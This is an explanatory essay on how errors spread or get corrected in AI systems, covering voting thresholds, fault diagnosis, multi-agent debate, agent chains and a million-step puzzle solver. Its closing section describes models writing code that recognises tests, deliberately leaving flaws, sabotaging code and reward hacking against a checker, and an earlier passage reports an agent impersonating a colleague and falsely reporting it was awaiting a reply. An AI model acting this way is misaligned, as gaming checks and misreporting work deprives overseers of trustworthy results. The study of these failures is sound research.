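When d is small, the d³ term hardly matters, so each vote multiplies the margin by about 3(1 − 2e)/2. This factor is greater than 1 exactly when e is less than 1/6, in which case a small margin grows until the d³ term stops it. If e is 1/6 or more, every vote shrinks the margin, however good the machines were to begin with.

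The 16 per cent limit on how often a voter can fail applies to the most favourable case, in which all three inputs should carry the same answer. A real computation also has to combine different signals, and those steps add error. When von Neumann placed votes between the steps of an arbitrary computation, his proof needed parts that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. With parts that fail 0.41 per cent of the time, the final output would be wrong up to 2 per cent of the time. The method was also impractical, since the number of parts roughly triples with each step in the chain. A calculation 160 steps long would need more parts than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

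### Dependent errors and bundles of lines

Everything so far assumes that the three machines err independently. Without that assumption, von Neumann could guarantee only that the output's error rate is at most e + 3x. This bound is always greater than x, so each stage may increase the error rate.

Majority voting can increase the error rate even when the voter is perfect. Suppose each of three machines is wrong on 10 questions out of 100. If A and B are wrong together on five, A and C on another five, and B and C on five more, the majority is wrong on 15. A more realistic worry is that the machines always make the same mistakes, because voting then corrects nothing and the voter adds its own errors. If the voter fails with probability e = 0.05, an error rate of 0.10 rises to 0.14 after one vote and 0.176 after two. With repeated votes it drifts to one half, as it does for the memory cell.

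Von Neumann's more practical design carries each signal on a bundle of many lines. The bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of its lines carry a yes, and no if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Layers that compute alternate with layers that clean up the signal. In one version of the clean-up layer, each new line takes the majority value of three old ones. If 10 per cent of the old lines are wrong, the errors are scattered at random, and the components that take the majority work correctly, only 2.8 per cent of the new lines are wrong.

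This design tolerates parts that fail up to about 1.07 per cent of the time. If parts fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3 per cent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in a few out of ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann thought this was impractical with the technology of the day, though perhaps not for nerve cells.

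The wrong lines have to be scattered, because if three lines that vote together share one source, an error in that source makes the vote wrong. So the design shuffles the lines before each clean-up. Without the shuffle, a signal can return to the part it came from, and "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". Von Neumann also admitted that a fixed failure probability was unrealistic, because a part's reliability may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings.

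This is a much bigger problem for language models than it was for vacuum tubes. A misleading question raises the error rate of every copy of a model at once, and shuffling the lines doesn't help because they all carry answers to the same question.

### The exact thresholds

Von Neumann had shown that one method of correction fails when e reaches 1/6, which left open whether a cleverer method might succeed. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller closed the question for parts with three inputs in 1991, and Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to any odd number of inputs, k. Their theorem applies to networks in which each part sends its output to only one other part. Reliable computation is possible if and only if each part's failure rate is below

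1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Inputs to each part | Highest tolerable failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 23.3 |
| 7 | 27.1 |
| 9 | 29.7 |

"Reliable" here means only that the output is right more than half the time, by a margin that does not shrink to zero as the computation grows. If the members' error rate is above the threshold, a network with enough layers cannot reliably preserve even a single yes-or-no answer.

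The table suggests that votes with more inputs can make up for less reliable voters, but it compares parts with the same failure rate. A language model weighing nine long arguments may well make more mistakes than one weighing three.

### Votes among language models

In many AI systems the voter is a few lines of code that count matching answers. Its failure rate is close to zero, well below the threshold of 1/6. Proofs, plans and reports are harder to count, because two of them may agree in different words or reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. A developer may then ask a model to combine them, and e becomes that model's error rate. GPT-5.5's miss rate and false alarm rate were both above 20 per cent on Kong and colleagues' difficult proofs. Judging a proof is a different task from counting votes, but a combiner with similar error rates would exceed von Neumann's limit.

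*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested the three-machine design with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each model read saved European Chemicals Agency web pages on nine substances, ten times per page, and listed each substance's official hazard statements. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini failed on 7 of 69 runs and Qwen on 30 of 70, while the vote among the three failed on 1 of 70.

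The vote protected well against a bad choice of model, but it did no better than the best of the three models alone. The researchers also calculated that a voter failing 5 per cent of the time would eliminate most of the vote's advantage over Gemini. The vote's single failure occurred after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The fallback procedure then required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them had left out a statement.

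The errors clustered by substance. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen failed on all ten runs for each of three substances. The vote did well largely because the two models failed on different substances, which could easily be luck with so few substances.

Some proposals for AI systems use the classical voting formula without this caution. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that a vote among up to 13 agents, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, reduces errors to 3.4 per million. A figure of that size is plausible if the agents' errors are independent. But if one task in a thousand misled all 13 agents in the same way, the error rate would be at least 1,000 per million. Measuring a rate as low as 3.4 per million would also take millions of tasks with known answers.

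*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) states the conditions more carefully, for a long chain of steps in which any wrong step ruins the result. At each step the system samples many answers and keeps the most common one. Suppose there are ten possible wrong answers, and the right answer is at least 20 percentage points more likely than any of them. By the paper's bound, about 690 independent samples per step keep the failure rate of a 1,000-step chain below 1 per cent, and about 1,040 are enough for a million steps. The number of samples needed therefore grows slowly with the length of the chain. The right answer's lead matters more, because if a wrong answer is the most likely one at some step, taking more samples makes the system more likely to choose it.

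*Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes copies of one unchanging model as a maximally correlated group. This slightly overstates the correlation when the model's word choice is partly random, since two runs can differ.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves an analogue of the threshold theorems for checkers that filter answers rather than count them. The measure of quality is instead the checker's likelihood ratio, which for acceptance is how many times more often it passes right outputs than wrong ones. A checker that passes 95 per cent of right outputs and 30 per cent of wrong ones has a ratio of about 3.2. Passing three such independent checks would multiply the odds that an output is right by about 32, but correlation between checks limits this gain too.

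### How many units must be sound

Voting requires several machines to do the same job. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966; journal version 1967), Preparata, Metze and Chien considered computers whose units do different jobs but can test one another. They expected the next generation of computers to be built from chips that could do this.

Each unit in their model is either sound or faulty. A sound unit always reports correctly whether a unit it tests is faulty, while a faulty unit may report anything, including a deliberate lie. Somebody must then identify the faulty units from all the reports, knowing only that there are at most t of them.

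This is impossible with only 2t units, whatever tests they perform. Suppose the units are split into two groups of t, and each unit reports that those it tests in its own group are sound and those it tests in the other are faulty. These reports are possible if the first group is sound and the second faulty, because sound units report correctly and faulty units may report anything. They are equally possible if the second group is sound and the first faulty, so nobody can tell from the reports which group is faulty. With fewer than 2t units, two smaller groups produce the same ambiguity.

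Diagnosis is possible with 2t + 1 units if at most t are faulty and every unit tests every other. At least t + 1 units are then sound, and they all clear one another, so the reports will show at least one group of that size or larger whose members all clear one another. Any such group has a sound member, because at most t units are faulty. That member has cleared the others, so they are sound too, and their reports on the remaining units are correct.

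Preparata and colleagues also proved that each unit needs at least t testers. Suppose a unit has only t − 1 testers and all of them are faulty. The total number of faults could then be t − 1 if the unit is sound, or t if it is faulty. Both totals are within the limit, and no sound unit has tested this one, so the reports cannot show whether it is faulty.

A network of n units therefore needs at least nt tests to locate up to t faults. For 10 faults, the smallest possible network has 21 units and 210 tests. Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, discuss schemes that only narrow the faults down to a small set, which may include some sound units. If that set can have up to t members, about half as many tests are enough. This would suit AI systems that can easily replace a good answer discarded by mistake.

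### A ring of five

The report's main example has five units, A, B, C, D and E, arranged in a ring, with each testing the next. Suppose their tests give the following results.

| Test | Report |
|---|---|
| A tests B | clears |
| B tests C | accuses |
| C tests D | accuses |
| D tests E | clears |
| E tests A | clears |

If at most one unit is faulty, it must be C. B accused C, so B or C is faulty. C accused D, so C or D is faulty. Only a fault in C explains both accusations. C would still be the faulty unit if it had cleared D. The only other suspect would then be B, but if B were the only faulty unit, A would be sound and would not have cleared it.

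If as many as two units may be faulty, the reports no longer identify every faulty unit. C could be faulty alone or together with D, since a faulty D could still have cleared E. Locating two faults at once requires two testers for each unit, and here each has only one. The reports still show that C is faulty. If C were sound, B would have to be faulty for accusing it, A for clearing B, E for clearing A, and D for clearing E, which makes four faults when there can be at most two. An engineer can replace C and run the tests again to find out whether D is faulty. Preparata and colleagues call this sequential diagnosis.

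### Pairs that test each other

If up to t units may be faulty, a network can have 2t + 1 units, each tested by t others, and still fail to identify the faulty ones. Suppose there are three units and at most one is faulty. A and B test each other, and A also tests C, so every unit has a tester. If A and B report each other as faulty and A reports that C is working, the faulty unit could be either A or B. If the units are instead arranged in a ring, so that A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, the results always identify any faulty unit.

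S. L. Hakimi and A. T. Amin proved in 1974 that if no two units test each other, having at least 2t + 1 units and at least t testers for each unit is enough to locate up to t faults. According to Thulasiraman and Su's survey in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, they also gave the first complete description of which networks can do this.

If two AI systems review each other's work and each rejects the other's judgement, at least one of them is wrong, but their verdicts alone can't show which. A third system helps only if somebody has reason to think at most one of the three is wrong.

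### Whether AI systems fit the assumptions

In *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks*, Ahlswede and Aydinian (2007) set out the conditions of the mutual-testing model: sound units report correctly, faulty units are unreliable, the number of faulty units is limited, and faults are permanent. For language models, only the condition that faulty units are unreliable is easy to accept, because it hardly restricts how those units behave.

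No language model is a sound tester in this sense, since all of them sometimes miss errors and raise false alarms. A single false alarm can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose all five units in the ring are sound, but A mistakenly accuses B and the other four reports are clearances. A faulty B that happened to clear C would produce exactly the same reports, so the engineer removes a good unit and keeps the one that made the mistake.

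The theorem fits better if it is applied to one question at a time. A model then counts as sound if it can answer that question and faulty if it cannot. Tunctürk and colleagues' results suggest this is reasonable, because for any given substance, each of their models failed on either most runs or none. A model that can solve a problem is also more likely to judge other solutions to it correctly, though it may still reject a correct proof for leaving out a detail that proofs customarily omit.

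On this reading, the assumption that faults are permanent holds within a single question but not from one question to the next. Unlike a chip, which will probably still work a few hours after passing its tests, a model that was right about acetone may be wrong about nicotine, so the network has to repeat its tests for every new question. Replacing a faulty unit with another copy of the same model will often bring the fault back.

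The limit on the number of faults is the hardest assumption to defend. The theorem requires a sound majority on every question, which a high average accuracy does not guarantee. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no arrangement of tests among them could have revealed the errors on those items. Nobody knows beforehand which items these will be.

### What probability can recover

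Engineers, too, objected to a fixed limit on faults, because a large computer will have more broken parts than a small one. In *Reliable Fault Diagnosis with Few Tests*, Pelc and Upfal (1998) instead assumed that each unit is faulty with a probability p below one half, independently of the others. They still assumed that working units test others without error. Pelc and Upfal aimed to diagnose every unit correctly with high probability, whatever the faulty units report.

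A simple method is to have a committee test every unit and accept the majority of its reports. This works whenever most of the committee is sound. If 20 per cent of units are faulty, a committee of 11 has a faulty majority about 1.2 per cent of the time, and a committee of 21 about 0.1 per cent. These figures don't depend on the size of the network. For 1,000 units, a committee of 21 needs about 21,000 tests, whereas guaranteed diagnosis of up to 200 faults would need at least 200,000. Choosing each test based on earlier results reduces the number further, because once the committee has identified one sound member, that member can test the rest by itself.

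The value of p must be below one half because the same reports could always have come from a network with the faulty and sound units swapped. The only reason to prefer one explanation over the other is that it involves fewer faults.

Other models allow sound testers to miss faults. In *Intermittent fault diagnosis in multiprocessor systems* (Blough, Sullivan and Masson, 1992), a sound unit detects a fault only with some probability, because the fault comes and goes or the test is incomplete. *Fast diagnosis of multiprocessor systems with random faults* (Diks and Pelc, 1993) showed that repeating tests overcomes this. Its method divides the n units into groups whose size grows with the logarithm of n, has the members of each group test one another several times, and takes a majority. The total number of tests is proportional to n log n.

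For example, suppose 20 per cent of units are faulty and a sound tester detects a fault 40 per cent of the time. After one round of tests, only about 32 per cent of a faulty unit's testers can be relied on to accuse it, which is too few for a majority. After three rounds, a sound tester has a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³) of having found the fault, so about 63 per cent of testers accuse the unit.

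This calculation assumes that a tester that misses a fault in one round has a fresh chance of finding it in the next. If the tester misses the same fault every time, the share stays at 32 per cent and the majority keeps clearing a faulty unit. The calculation also assumes that sound testers never accuse other sound units, but language models regularly do.

*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) showed that if most units are sound and the network is well connected, a fixed number of testers per unit is enough to classify almost all units correctly, however large the network. *Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) showed that nearly the same is possible when sound testers sometimes mistake a sound unit for a corrupt one, or a corrupt unit for a sound one. The number of questions grows in proportion to n, the number of units, if the sound units have a clear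 majority, such as 60 per cent, but must grow like n log n if their majority is very small.

Alweiss's method also involves asking the same tester the same question repeatedly and treating the answers as independent. If they were, the majority of nine answers from a tester that is right 80 per cent of the time would be right 98 per cent of the time. But a real model's answers can be far from independent. When Kong and colleagues' trained checker judged correct proofs eight times each, its verdicts hardly changed, so no number of repetitions would have removed most of its false alarms.

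The probabilistic theorems therefore tolerate surprisingly poor testers, provided that their mistakes are independent from one test to the next. Language models are often much better testers than the theorems require, but they repeat their mistakes. *On the diagnosability of multicomputer systems with homogeneous and incomplete tests* covers a case closer to that of language models, in which every unit's tests can detect only the same limited set of faults. Adding more testers of the same kind cannot reveal faults outside that set, although a different kind of test might.

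### Who reads the reports

Thulasiraman and Su note that most methods of diagnosis also rely on a single, highly reliable supervisor to read all the reports, an assumption the formal list leaves out. An AI system can often meet this condition, because an ordinary program can compare the entries in a table of acceptances and rejections. If a language model reads the reports instead, the diagnosis again depends on an unreliable part.

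Some designs have no supervisor. In one that the survey describes, a unit accepts a neighbour's reports only after testing that neighbour and finding it sound, so reports travel along chains of units that have checked one another. Each unit then needs t + 1 testers rather than t, so that at least one is sound.

Even these networks have a planner. *Is this correct?* (2022) points out that von Neumann's model needs somebody to duplicate the computation, and that the mutual-testing model lets an engineer lay out the tests beforehand. An engineer can plan in this way for a fixed panel of models, but it is much harder when agents decide for themselves whose results to use, because the network then forms as they work.

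## How errors spread or stop when AI agents discuss and pass on work

AI agents that work together mostly either discuss a question or pass work along a chain. In a discussion, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They can correct a mistake this way, but an agent that has made one can also persuade others of it. In a chain, each agent builds on what an earlier agent produced, so a mistake carries forward until an agent notices it.

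### How discussion changes a group's answer

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent answers again. The group may repeat steps 2 and 3 for several rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although no judge decides between the agents and they need not take opposite sides. Yilun Du and colleagues tried it in 2023 with copies of a single model and reported gains in arithmetic and strategic reasoning. Other groups soon reported gains in tasks such as translation.

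However, when agents that discuss a question outperform a single agent, the discussion may not be the cause. The gain could also come from voting on several answers, or from agents looking at the question a second time. A fair test therefore compares discussion with a vote on the agents' first answers, or with agents that revise their answers alone.

Discussion has a break-even point, just as revision by a single model does. A round of discussion raises the share of right agents only when that share starts below c/(c + v), where c is the share of wrong agents that switch to the right answer and v is the share of right agents that switch to a wrong one. If c = 0.20 and v = 0.10, the break-even point is 67 per cent. A group that starts with 50 per cent of its agents right then gains 5 percentage points, while one that starts at 80 per cent loses 4.

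Agents often conform, meaning they adopt the most common answer. Conformity alone does not change the result of a vote. If six of ten agents agree and the other four join them, the same answer wins, whether it is right or wrong. But conformity prevents a minority with the right answer from persuading the rest, and it makes agreement a much weaker sign that the answer is right. Discussion does worse than a vote on the first answers only if some agents leave a correct majority or settle a tie the wrong way.

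### Agents that give up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that discussion often does worse than that first vote. They formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group answered questions on common sense, general knowledge and school arithmetic, then discussed them for two rounds.

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in 9. It fell for all ten groups on common sense and for seven on general knowledge, but rose for six on arithmetic. A group of one Llama and two Mistral agents had the largest drop, from 40 to 28 per cent on general knowledge. Many of the other changes were a point or two, which is within the margin of error for samples of 100 questions.

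Wynn and colleagues found that more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, which looks like conformity. But in a group of three, if the other two agents agree on a wrong answer, the majority vote is already wrong, and the third agent's switch can't lower group accuracy. The drop in group accuracy must therefore have come partly from other switches. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not reduce the harmful switches.

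A group with one copy of each model did gain from discussion, by 5.6 points on general knowledge and 3.4 on arithmetic. But after discussion it still scored only 63.4 per cent on general knowledge, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6. A user who knew which model was best would have done better to ask only that one.

### Ten copies of the same model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether the content of other agents' arguments matters. They ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds under each of three conditions. In the first, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning. In the second, each agent saw only its own previous answer and corrected itself. In the third, a control, each agent read reasoning about unrelated questions. A vote decided the final answer in every condition. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly,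 with a single agent's first attempt for comparison.

| | Single agent | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic: Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Arithmetic: Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| University subjects: Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| University subjects: Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
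| University subjects: Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Discussion did worse than isolated self-correction in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, because every agent read the others' reasoning. Compared with a single agent, discussion and isolated self-correction both seem to have more than doubled Qwen's accuracy in arithmetic, so the gain did not require discussion.

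Unrelated reasoning did better than relevant reasoning in five of the six rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated reasoning was not pure noise, since it may have shown the agents useful methods or formats. Still, if agents had benefited from checking one another's arguments, discussion should have done better.

Discussion harmed Ministral's arithmetic most. In each round, 70 per cent of the agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one, while only 10.7 per cent of those with a wrong answer switched to the right one. At those rates, discussion lowers accuracy in any group that starts with more than 13 per cent of its answers right. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53 per cent of the questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7 per cent.

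The pattern is milder for Qwen on the university subjects, where 18.9 per cent of wrong agents recovered and 12.9 per cent of right agents switched to a wrong answer. At those rates, gains and losses cancel out when 59 per cent of agents start out right. A single Qwen agent started at 57.3 per cent, so the exchange could add almost nothing to accuracy, although Bertalanič and Fortuna treat it as helpful and blame the vote for spoiling it. Discussion did increase agreement, with 90.1 per cent of Qwen's agents giving the same answer, compared with 81.7 per cent after self-correction, but accuracy was 6 points lower.

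Showing each agent fewer answers hardly helped. On arithmetic, Qwen's agents adopted the most common answer 69.4 per cent of the time when they saw two others, and 73.4 per cent when they saw nine. These results all come from small, identical models without assigned roles. The procedure also cut each agent's reasoning to about 140 tokens before the others read it, which may have removed the step that would have settled a disagreement.

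### Where discussion has helped

The best recent evidence for discussion comes from stronger models and longer tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by researchers at Google, tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. The study compared a single agent with four designs:

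- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task in several rounds and reach a consensus.
- **Centralised:** a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results before combining them.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs agents that can also talk to one another.

Averaged over all tasks, teams that discussed their work succeeded about as often as single agents (47.7 against 46.6 per cent). But on financial analysis, they succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, against 34.9 per cent for single agents. Most of that gain came from having several agents, since teams whose agents worked independently reached about 55 per cent. Several agents could look through different filings and news reports at once, which helped even when they didn't communicate.

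Results from web research tasks are better evidence that discussion between agents helps. On these tasks, teams whose agents worked independently did about a third worse than a single agent, while teams whose agents discussed their work did 9 per cent better. In a later test on the same tasks, Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded 36 per cent of the time alone, 40 per cent in an independent team and 50 per cent in a discussing team. For GPT-5.2, discussion added only 3 percentage points.

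Mixing models may help a little. A team of two GPT-5 agents and one weaker GPT-5-nano agent succeeded on 56 per cent of the web tasks, compared with 50 per cent for a team of only GPT-5 agents. Across six mixed teams that discussed, the average gain over a team of the stronger model was 2 points, and Kim, Gu and colleagues credit much of it to the stronger member. With about 100 tasks, a 2-point gain could easily be chance. Mixed teams with a coordinator did an average of 12.6 points worse than teams of the stronger model.

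Discussion helps most when the agents have different information and when a single agent often fails. In one study, teams tended to stop improving on a single agent once that agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. It also makes sense for agents to answer alone first, because a group that starts from one agent's answer may have only that agent's mistake to discuss.

The study was meant to give every design the same computing budget, but its figures are hard to reconcile with that. Teams that discussed their work took 26 turns on average, compared with 7 for single agents, and had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. A single agent given the teams' full budget might have closed some of the gap.

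### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task has n steps, each step is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result. The result is then right with probability (1 − p)^n. If each step is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a 100-step task comes out right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

Now add the checker from the earlier worked example at each step, with a miss rate of m = 0.30 and a false alarm rate of f = 0.05. As before, revision fixes half of the detected errors (r = 0.5) and spoils half of the right steps that the checker rejects (h = 0.5). The error rate per step becomes

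p(1 − (1 − m)r) + (1 − p)fh.

The first part covers errors that survive, and the second covers correct steps that revision makes wrong. The error rate per step therefore rises from 1 to 3.1 per cent, so the whole chain is correct only 4 per cent of the time.

With the same checker, the error rate among accepted steps is much lower, at 0.32 per cent, if the agent discards a rejected step and tries again from scratch.

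| Procedure | Chance that all 100 steps are right | Steps attempted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37% | 100 |
| Check each step and revise what fails | 4% | 100, plus about 6 revisions |
| Check each step and redo what fails | 73% | 106 |
| Check only the end result and redo the whole chain if it fails | 65% | 186 |

The table makes checking only at the end look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes the checker examines a 100-step result as well as it examines one step. Redoing a step also works only if the new attempt is independent of the old one. If an agent makes the same error each time it tries a step, either the checker eventually accepts the error or the chain never finishes.

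Real chains can be more or less reliable than the formula predicts. A later agent may correct an earlier mistake or never use the false result, but one wrong assumption can also make many later steps wrong.

### What Google's amplification figures measure

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and that a coordinator that verifies the work reduces this to 4.4. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of the tasks, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often.

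The paper defines two kinds of amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Trace-level amplification estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run's records. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. The table shows both kinds, with the task-level ratios calculated from the average success rates.

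| Design | Success rate | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The trace-level amplification figures are hard to interpret. Independent agents have by far the highest figure, even though they exchange no messages and the paper counts no coordination failures among them. Trace-level amplification also did not predict success on its own once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

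The paper's counts of particular errors are better evidence that a coordinator helps. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1 per cent in centralised teams and 16.8 per cent in independent ones. The rate at which agents left out information they already had was 8.3 per cent in centralised teams and 24.1 per cent in independent ones. But coordination takes effort that the agents could have spent on the task, which may be why centralised teams succeeded no more often than single agents overall.

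Teams' final success rates ranged from 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent's to 70.0 per cent lower. A centralised team raised success on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, the largest gain. The largest drop was on the Minecraft tasks, where an independent team lowered success from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. These tasks involve looking up a recipe, moving the ingredients into place and crafting the item. A centralised team assigned each step to a different agent, although the crafting agent could have done all three. That team succeeded 28.2 per cent of the time.

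### Following a false claim through a team

Researchers can check whether errors grow along a chain of agents by breaking each agent's output into separate claims and tracking each claim from one agent to the next. Searching for the original wording is not enough because, as *From Spark to Fire* (2026) notes, an agent may paraphrase a false claim or rely on it without stating it.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. The agents wrote about ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each agent saw everything the earlier ones had written. The researchers gave every response a "hallucination score" from 0 to 1, based on how well its claims matched a list of reference facts and on a language model's judgement. In the chains of three, the average score fell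 from 0.422 to 0.272, which means unsupported material shrank along the chain instead of building up.

However, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, probably because the hallucination score penalises any claim without a close match in the reference list, even if it is true. An agent can lower the score by cutting unusual details, some of which will be correct. Language models also know the subjects well, which makes errors easier to correct than they would be for a fact that only the first agent had seen.

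Repetition makes a false claim harder to remove. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents scheduled meetings through shared message boards while hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the claim, the researchers asked the agent again. When agents could see the full conversation, they gave the false answer 58 per cent of the time. Removing only the most influential message reduced this to 50 per cent, but removing the repeated false claims reduced it to 2 per cent. Correcting one message may therefore achieve little if copies of the claim remain elsewhere.

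Agents can also draw false conclusions from true information. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested 1,090 rumours about six events discussed on Twitter. The agents read true fragments that suggested a connection without establishing it. Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours, and acceptance stayed above 50 per cent after a majority vote or a second look at the same evidence, neither of which gives the agents new information.

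The record of a long task often contains evidence that could have stopped the error. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In half of the runs, the error arose in the first fifth of the task. In 72 per cent, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it.

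In one of their examples, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the failed runs, but no response ever removed the error. This is largely because the researchers sampled only failed runs, and a run in which an agent removed the error in time would probably have succeeded. The study is more useful for showing what a repair would have needed. Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it would not have been enough, because the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agents would have followed again.

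### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that a very long chain of steps can succeed if errors are caught at each one. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

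The system, called MAKER, made each move as follows.

1. It gave the small model GPT-4.1-mini the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model proposed the next move and the position that would result from it.
3. The system discarded the response if it was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens.
4. It kept asking for new responses until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next step.

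The lead of three matters a great deal over so many steps. Suppose each response is wrong with probability p, independently, and that all wrong responses agree, which is the worst case for a vote. With a required lead of k votes, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.001, a lead of two leaves about one error in a million steps, and the full solution is right only 35 per cent of the time. A lead of three leaves about one error in a billion steps, and the full solution is right 99.9 per cent of the time. In the 100-step example, where p is 0.01, a lead of two would make the whole chain right 99 per cent of the time.

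The formula works only if errors are close to independent. In a test of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two separate runs never erred on the same step. But in the full solution, the model erred repeatedly on some steps, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding long or badly formatted answers made these shared errors less common. The solution would still have failed if the model had usually preferred the same wrong move on even one step.

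The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers knew the steps in advance and supplied a strategy that works at every step. Each agent needed only the position of the disks, so none had to read a long history. Each answer was short enough for ordinary code to compare exactly, which avoided von Neumann's problem of an unreliable vote. The researchers could also measure the model's error rate beforehand, because they knew the right moves.

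Small steps also keep costs down. If each agent had to make many moves before a vote, two agents would rarely produce the same sequence, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves. Dividing up a research project or a large program this way is much harder, because someone must first work out the steps, and the answers are harder to compare. Meyerson and colleagues chose to test only whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave open how a system could work out the steps by itself.

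## When the system being checked may mislead: hidden reasoning, debate and collusion

The wrong moves in MAKER's puzzle were honest errors, since GPT-4.1-mini gained nothing by making them. Other errors serve an aim. A model rewarded for passing a test may write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, and a model with a goal of its own could leave a flaw in a program on purpose. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. An error can serve an aim without anything like human intent, as long as it gets the system something, such as a higher score, and the system makes it more often for that reason.

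Theories of random faults assume that a component's errors are independent of the checker's weaknesses. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of error, and a checker misses 1 per cent of the errors in each of nine kinds and 91 per cent in the tenth. It will miss 10 per cent of errors from a system that errs at random, but 91 per cent from a system that selects errors to get past the checker and so makes only the tenth kind.

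Training can produce this result without any planning by the model. In the earlier example, a generator made 200 errors in 1,000 outputs, of which the checker rejected 140 and accepted 60. If developers train the generator by rewarding whatever the checker accepts, they discourage the kinds of error the checker catches and reinforce those it misses. In the extreme case, the generator stops making the 140 errors that were caught and keeps making the 60 that were missed. It is more accurate, but the checker catches none of its remaining errors. Researchers call this reward hacking.

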